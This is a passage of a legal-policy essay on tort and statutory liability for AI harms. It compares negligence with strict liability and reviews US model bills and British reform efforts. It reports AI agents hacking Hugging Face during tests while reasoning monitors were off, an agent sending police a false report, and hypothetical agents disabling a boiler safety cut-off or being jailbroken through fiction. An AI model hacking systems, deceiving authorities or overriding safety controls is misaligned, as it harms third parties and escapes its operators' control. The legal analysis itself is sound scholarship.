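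Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that two independent research firms published their own technical reports on the same day in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model, so product liability would not apply to it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, also took part, but OpenAI was running those copies itself, so it had not sold or distributed them either. Similarly, if a carmaker's test driver hits a pedestrian, the carmaker has not sold the car involved, even if dealers stock the same model.

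A negligence claim would have much better evidence. OpenAI already had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved that version with hindsight. It also found that the set-up it uses for ChatGPT can make such attacks more than 100 times less likely.

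OpenAI could reply that it weakened the safeguards to learn what the models could do, and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. This reply explains the weakened safeguards better than the missing monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents and still learned what they could do.

Even so, Hugging Face might not recover its losses in negligence. American courts generally refuse compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss, without injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on protecting itself. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, currently offers no remedy for that, and much of Hugging Face's loss may be of this kind. If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the family could have sued for negligence,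 but still not for a defective product.

Other plaintiffs have avoided both bodies of law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which it filed with three other advocacy groups in November 2026, cites the July incident and alleges many later ones, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups are seeking a California court order against OpenAI and four other developers. They do not ask for damages or base their case on a defective product.

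### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law, including a new duty for developers to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it.

Judging the developer's conduct would help people who lose only money. But in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who lost money relying on an audit could not recover for the accountants' carelessness. Under the same rule, a developer whose badly tested sales agent cheats a customer may owe the customer nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks the cases differ because the developer made the agent and its tendency to deceive. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), the same court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud, because the bank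 allegedly should have known of the risk.

The duty has to be narrow. A general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, for instance, could make OpenAI liable to people who grieved when it withdrew GPT-4o.

The other change would let an injured person take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless when a model does something that would be criminal for a person, or clearly violates the safety expectations of users or other people. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Under either version, a careful developer could still win, whereas under Geistfeld's remedy a malfunction would be enough for liability.

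Ramakrishnan also expects this rule to help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness. Many independent specialists used to work for the large developers and may still own shares in them. Testing organizations need permission from the developers to study their models.

The rule fits the Hugging Face attack well, since a person who did the same thing would probably have committed a crime. Case A is less clear because, although an agent that disables a boiler's safety cut-off violates an obvious expectation, the firm that left the cut-off unprotected looks at least as careless as the model's developer. In Case B the original model recommended a doctor, so the diet company seems to be the careless party. In Case C the chatbot wrote what the user had presented as a scene in a novel, which is not a crime for a human author, so the bystander would have to rely on safety expectations instead.

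Some scholars would treat a model like an employee and hold the developer liable for its wrongs. Ramakrishnan objects that this can miss the developer's own failure. Suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots about suicidal thoughts, and a week later asks another for the heights of nearby buildings. The second chatbot has no access to the first conversation, so its answer isn't careless. The developer may still be at fault for not connecting the two.

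### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), quoted by Ramakrishnan, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some harm comes from emergent behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. He thinks negligence fails in such cases because there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". The injured person therefore loses, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay.

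Weil builds on a familiar argument in economics. Suppose a truck driver takes a long route to the store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but a court will consider only how carefully the driver drove, not whether the detour was worth it. If drivers had to pay for every injury, they would take the detour only when the view was worth the added risk to them. Weil wants developers to make the same calculation before releasing a model.

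Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, even if the developer could not have made it safer. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge similarly said in 1951 that cricket should not be played on a ground where it always creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine*, OpenAI says instead that it took reasonable steps and tested the model thoroughly.

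Judging the developer's conduct works well when the developer knew, or should have known, that a serious risk remained. It does not help someone hurt by unforeseeable behavior, or by a model that was worth releasing despite its risks. Suppose a model brings the public $500 million in benefits and is expected to cause $50 million in injuries. Releasing it is probably reasonable, so the injured people may get nothing under negligence law, whereas Weil would have the developer pay them.

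Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer may earn only a small part of the benefits its model creates. If it expects a profit of $30 million before paying $50 million in compensation, it would not release the model, even if the model would leave the public far better off. Weil would solve this with government subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidized developer would make its model refuse useful questions, such as what dose of a medicine is safe, if it had to pay whenever somebody misused the answer.

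Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Ramakrishnan doubts that releasing a model would qualify, because courts usually exempt activities in common use and people who only sell dangerous things, such as guns. The exemption for sellers would not have helped OpenAI in July, because it was running the agents itself.

Logue takes a middle position in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposing that companies pay for some physical harm without proof of fault. The scheme would be modeled on workers' compensation, and one condition would be that the risk is insurable. Abraham and Sharkey also want different rules for different kinds of AI harm, which seems more sensible than a single rule. Companies can insure against scattered injuries, such as those from bad medical advice, and include the cost in their prices, but they may be unable to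 do so for a catastrophe.

### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

Weil's other argument concerns causation. In negligence, a plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the developer was careless and its model caused the injury.

Suppose a developer skipped a week of tests, and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. Experts think the tests would have had a 60% chance of revealing the problem, and that the developer would then have had a 70% chance of fixing it. The tests would therefore have had a 42% chance of preventing the injury. The injured person normally has to show that this chance was more than 50%, so the claim fails even though the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the person would only have to show that the advice caused the injury.

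Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In warning cases, many courts presume that a person would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient had received too much of a drug. The court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had been missing for hours. The shipowner had to pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

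These cases show that a plaintiff like the one in the example might still reach a jury. But a judge's leniency is less predictable than a rule, and people deciding whether to sue or settle need to predict the outcome.

Strict liability would also leave a large part of the problem unsolved, because plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. A family would have to show that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, and the victim of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might even demand stronger proof of causation if they no longer heard evidence of the developer's fault.

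### Why a developer might avoid testing

A developer that tests for hidden abilities also creates evidence of what it knew. An injured person can use that evidence to prove carelessness and seek punitive damages, and it may help show that the model caused the injury. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote that line to a jury, and other companies may publish less as a result.

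Strict liability could partly ease this problem. If a developer has to pay for an injury whether or not it knew of the danger, finding a flaw early saves money. But punitive damages still depend on fault, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when a company has behaved badly.

Strict liability could also strengthen a developer's incentive to avoid creating evidence of harm. Once the injured person no longer has to prove carelessness, causation becomes the main issue. A document showing that the model can cause that kind of harm then becomes more useful to the injured person, and thorough testing no longer helps the developer's defense. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A hosted model leaves logs that can connect it to a cyberattack, while a downloaded copy may leave none, so publishing makes a lawsuit harder to win.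 In a negligence case, a jury can fault the developer for choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason. Strict liability doesn't consider whether that choice was reasonable, so nothing offsets the legal advantage of publishing.

Negligence suits also give plaintiffs a reason to look for evidence of fault, because they have to prove it. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before a competing Google model. If plaintiffs could win without such evidence, they would have less reason to look for it.

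Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger for AI developers. Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers could impose extra damages when a developer injures someone without having made reasonable efforts to look for such harm, or without having hired independent investigators. That would make failing to investigate more expensive under either rule.

### Harm that exceeds the developer's assets

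A developer cannot pay more than it has, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in harm, and it can choose basic, advanced or comprehensive safety measures.

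The table shows the developer's average cost for each choice, including the cost of the measures and its expected liability. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for a catastrophe if it has taken the measures the jury requires.

| | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measures | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
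| Expected harm to the public | $2 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Developer's total under strict liability | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million |
| Developer's total if the jury requires advanced measures | $60 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Developer's total if the jury requires comprehensive measures | $60 million | $75 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, basic measures are the developer's cheapest choice. Negligence improves on this if the jury requires advanced measures, because the developer then saves $10 million by taking them. But comprehensive measures are worth having, since they cost $150 million more than advanced ones and prevent another $800 million in expected harm. If the jury required them, the developer would take only basic measures, because it would rather risk bankruptcy. It would need more than $30 billion in assets before comprehensive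 measures became its cheapest choice under negligence, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan is right, up to a point, that negligence can do better. Insurance may not make up for the limits of negligence. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

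A developer that has already caused a disaster may also become more reckless. If it expects court judgments to bankrupt it, it has little to lose by rushing out another risky model that might earn enough to save the company. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can fix this, and that independent experts or officials need the legal power to check a developer's safety work before anyone gets hurt.

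## Draft laws that would redefine a defect for AI

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan would mostly leave it to judges to adapt existing law. Several legislators and campaigners want new statutes instead, and their drafts show where they expect existing law to fail injured people.

### What the model bill would change

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* deals most directly with behavior that appears after release. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill, which any state legislature can copy. It covers "frontier" models, which can do at least two kinds of mental work and could cause deaths or other serious harm if they ran without meaningful human control.

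Section 4 classifies such a model as a product, even if it keeps learning or the developer delivers it as a service. It also bars developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

The ban on that defense may achieve less than it seems to. Section 7 keeps each state's existing tests for defects, and in most states anyone bringing a design claim must prove that the risk was foreseeable. Banning the defense does not remove that requirement, so a developer could still win by showing that nobody could have known about that kind of danger.

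Section 7 also requires a court to consider several factors, including whether a person could have stopped the model in time, how the developer tested it, and whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust" against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning that removes safety training. The court must also consider monitoring after release, so the developer in the earlier example, whose staff was too small to read an urgent alert, could face a product liability claim as well as a negligence claim. Many of these factors concern the developer's conduct, so the bill brings much of negligence law into the definition of a defect.

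Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The list of records does not mention the model's weights, so an expert could rerun the model only if someone had kept the right version.

### Routine fine-tuning and open weights

Under section 5, the developer is the manufacturer unless somebody else's "substantial alteration" caused the harm, and the developer has to prove both the alteration and the causal link. The alteration must have changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update. Routine fine-tuning, prompting and use in line with the developer's documentation never count, and neither does any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". New York's highest court took the opposite view in *Robinson*, where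 it did not matter that the manufacturer could foresee the hole in the safety gate.

The bill does not define "routine". A definition based on frequency would work poorly, because people often strip the refusals out of open-weight models. A definition based on the purpose of the training would work better, since it would separate a company that trains a model on its customer service records from someone who trains it to answer forbidden requests. But even a good definition would make little difference for open-weight models. Every developer that publishes weights knows that others can fine-tune them in almost any direction, so the release enables nearly every later change and the exception would rarely apply.

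New Jersey's rule for altered machines also requires that the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced the danger. Adding that condition to the bill would make it fairer to developers.

The injured person would still have to prove a defect, but even a developer that followed the state of the art could lose if its practices fell short of those listed in section 7. An open-weight developer might therefore be liable for lacking a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, although a court could rely on the word "reasonably" to avoid that result.

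The bill also makes everyone who contributed to the harm jointly and severally liable, which normally means the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. For example, a court might award $1 million and assign 80% of the responsibility to a small company that fine-tuned a model and 20% to the original developer. If the small company can pay only $100,000, the developer would owe the remaining $900,000, even if it gave the weights away. A website that hosts the weights as a business counts as a distributor and could be liable too. Unlike the EU's 2024 directive, the bill has no exemption for non-commercial open-source releases.

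葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that they help defenders more than attackers. The model bill would not ban open weights, but a developer that expects to pay for harm caused by other people's changes to its model may stop publishing weights. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how dangerous the model is, but the bill applies the same rule to every frontier model.

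### The three cases under the model bill

In Case A, where an agent disables a boiler's safety cut-off, nobody altered the model, so its developer is clearly the manufacturer. The developer could not defend itself by calling the behavior unexpected. The resident would still have to show that the model was defective, and the firm's failure to lock the cut-off might fully explain what happened. If it did, the bill's rules on shared liability would not apply, because they depend on a defect in the model. The resident would then sue the firm under ordinary law, which the bill preserves.

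Case B changes most. The diet company's fine-tuning was routine, so the original developer remains the manufacturer and can no longer use the fine-tuning as a defense. The dispute becomes whether safety training is "reasonably robust" if harmless coaching records can undo it. The diet company may also be a manufacturer, because anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. Read literally, that definition also covers a student who runs a downloaded copy.

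In Case C, the bystander could cite the clause on jailbreaks, since recasting a request as fiction is a foreseeable one. The bill does not settle whether the user's crime breaks the chain of causation, which is the bystander's hardest problem. A defendant is liable only if its own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough for the law to count.

### The AI LEAD Act

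US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would let people sue over AI systems under federal law, and it follows the Restatements much more closely than the model bill does.

| | Model bill | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Date for judging the design | The state's existing rule, but maintenance also counts | Sale or distribution |
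| Proof of a safer design | If the state already requires it | Required for claims of careless design, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable" |
| Monitoring and updates after release | Relevant to whether there was a defect | No specific duty |
| Models released before the law | Covered for later injuries | Covered even for earlier injuries |

The Act's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that a behavior nobody chose falls outside the design. But the injured person must also prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the "foreseeable risks" at the time of sale or distribution. An unexpected behavior can count as a foreseeable risk only if the court describes the risk in general terms.

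A separate clause makes developers strictly liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. The Act takes that phrase from section 402A but does not define it. Courts might apply the consumer expectations test, under which a person injured by a bad design would not have to prove that a safer one existed.

A deployer is liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that alters what the product is or what it is for, and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The diet company's fine-tuning would probably not qualify, because developers publish weights partly for such uses. The company should still be liable as the developer of its own app, since the Act covers any AI application. But if a court treated only the underlying model as the product, the company could ask to leave the case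 as long as the original developer was in court and able to pay. That would be a poor result, because the company was best placed to test the coach.

A deployer may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This protects people injured by foreign models but puts a heavy burden on small businesses that use them.

The Act covers financial, reputational and emotional harm. The National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) compares the Act with *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman sued over sexual images that a chatbot had made from her photographs. She sued the chatbot's maker, not the users who had requested the images. Her injuries would fit the Act's definition of harm more easily than they would fit most product liability rules. Companies that suffer harm may be worse off, because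 the section on who can sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not businesses.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review object that it may be unfair, and perhaps unconstitutional, to apply the Act to harm that happened before it passed. The objection is strong because a new penalty cannot make past conduct safer. The model bill covers old models but only new injuries, which gives developers a reason to fix models already in use. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, the sponsors answer the broader worry about innovation by saying that they do not prescribe how companies must develop AI. Engineers are therefore free to choose their methods, but a developer may not find out whether those methods were good enough until a jury decides.

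In August 2026 the bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed the Act as introduced, the first stage. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page records that the Senate had sent it to the Judiciary Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would also treat a deployer that makes a substantial change as a developer.

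### The Senate proposals of September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, Hawley held a hearing on September 30, 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems. He summarized the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Hawley's bill requires fault, unlike strict liability. He planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the legislation, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

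According to 葉, the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. As 葉 describes it, the standard for developers is closer to negligence than to the recklessness standard Hawley had announced.

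The bill would not require anyone to show that the agent was a defective product or had been sold, so it could apply to OpenAI's unreleased research model, which product liability does not cover. It would do little for the people injured in Cases A, B and C, because it concerns hacking.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that some criminal laws are hard to apply to agents because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He thought existing tort law could support some claims but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized competition with China. Their concern applies more to rules that delay a release than to a duty to secure agents, though any liability adds cost.

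A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could help bystanders like the one in Case C.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project takes a slower approach, offering judges nonbinding principles drawn from existing common law. Geistfeld, who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, explained in 2024 that there were too few court decisions on AI to summarize in a Restatement.

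The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so it would include a suicide or a scalding but not the purely financial losses of a company hacked by an AI agent. The Institute says this limit keeps the scope clear and avoids overlap with its other projects on privacy and defamation, but that it may take a broader approach later.

The American Law Institute began the project in October 2024 and shares drafts only with members and participants. The published list of participants includes judges, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and scholars who disagree about product liability, such as Choi, Sharkey and Wagner.

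The two leaders' articles are the best public clue to the project's direction, although the Institute warns that such writing does not necessarily represent its position. Geistfeld wants to revive strict liability for malfunctions, while Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. The final text could include both approaches, since an injured person can often bring both claims. A rule making companies pay for every injury their AI causes seems unlikely. Geistfeld argues that mainstream theory favors such a rule only because it leaves out the higher cost of compensating people through liability insurance. This objection applies less to the model bill because the bill still requires a defect.

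### Two British reviews

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 put the EU's 1985 directive into national law, and Britain has not adopted the 2024 directive. Two bodies have recently examined whether the older rules are adequate for AI.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on July 7, 2026. The taskforce concluded that England does not need a special liability regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Its position had changed little since its draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

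According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of that draft, the taskforce thought the 1987 Act probably covers an AI system only if it is built into a physical product. The diet coach in Case B and the chatbot in Case C would then fall outside the Act. The resident in Case A could argue that the agent was part of the heating system, but the firm in that case could reply that it had only connected software to someone else's boiler. If the Act did not apply, all three injured people would have to prove negligence.

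The draft comes close to the model bill on surprising behavior without any new statute. A developer might argue that its model learned something new and that this broke the chain of causation, as an extraordinary natural event can. The taskforce expected courts to be slow to accept that argument. But it thought a company further up the supply chain would very rarely be responsible for somebody else's deliberate misuse. A possible exception is a developer that knowingly creates a dangerous model without suitable safeguards. The bystander in Case C would need that exception, and would have a better chance than most because the developer was running the chatbot itself.

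Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less satisfied with existing law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and objects that large developers can too easily pass liability on to deployers. The taskforce was describing the law, not proposing reforms, so the two disagree mainly about how well negligence works for someone who cannot see inside a model.

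The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, would extend strict liability. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Its main provisional proposals, set out in the Law Commission's *Product liability* project page, are to:

- treat software and AI systems as products, including those that people download
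- clarify who is liable when somebody substantially modifies a product after supply
- give courts a more structured test for a defect
- presume a defect in cases of exceptional difficulty with evidence, unless the company disproves it
- restart the final deadline for claims when a producer substantially modifies its product

These proposals would bring all three cases within the Act and move Britain closer to the 2024 directive. The Commission would also keep the existing defenses, updated for digital products. One of them protects a producer if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, so a developer's liability for a hosted model would depend largely on whether the update takes account of the developer's continuing control over the model.

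The consultation runs from October 8, 2026 to January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government plans a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the second consultation will build on the Commission's review, but that ministers have not yet decided whether to create civil claims, legal duties for software companies, or both.
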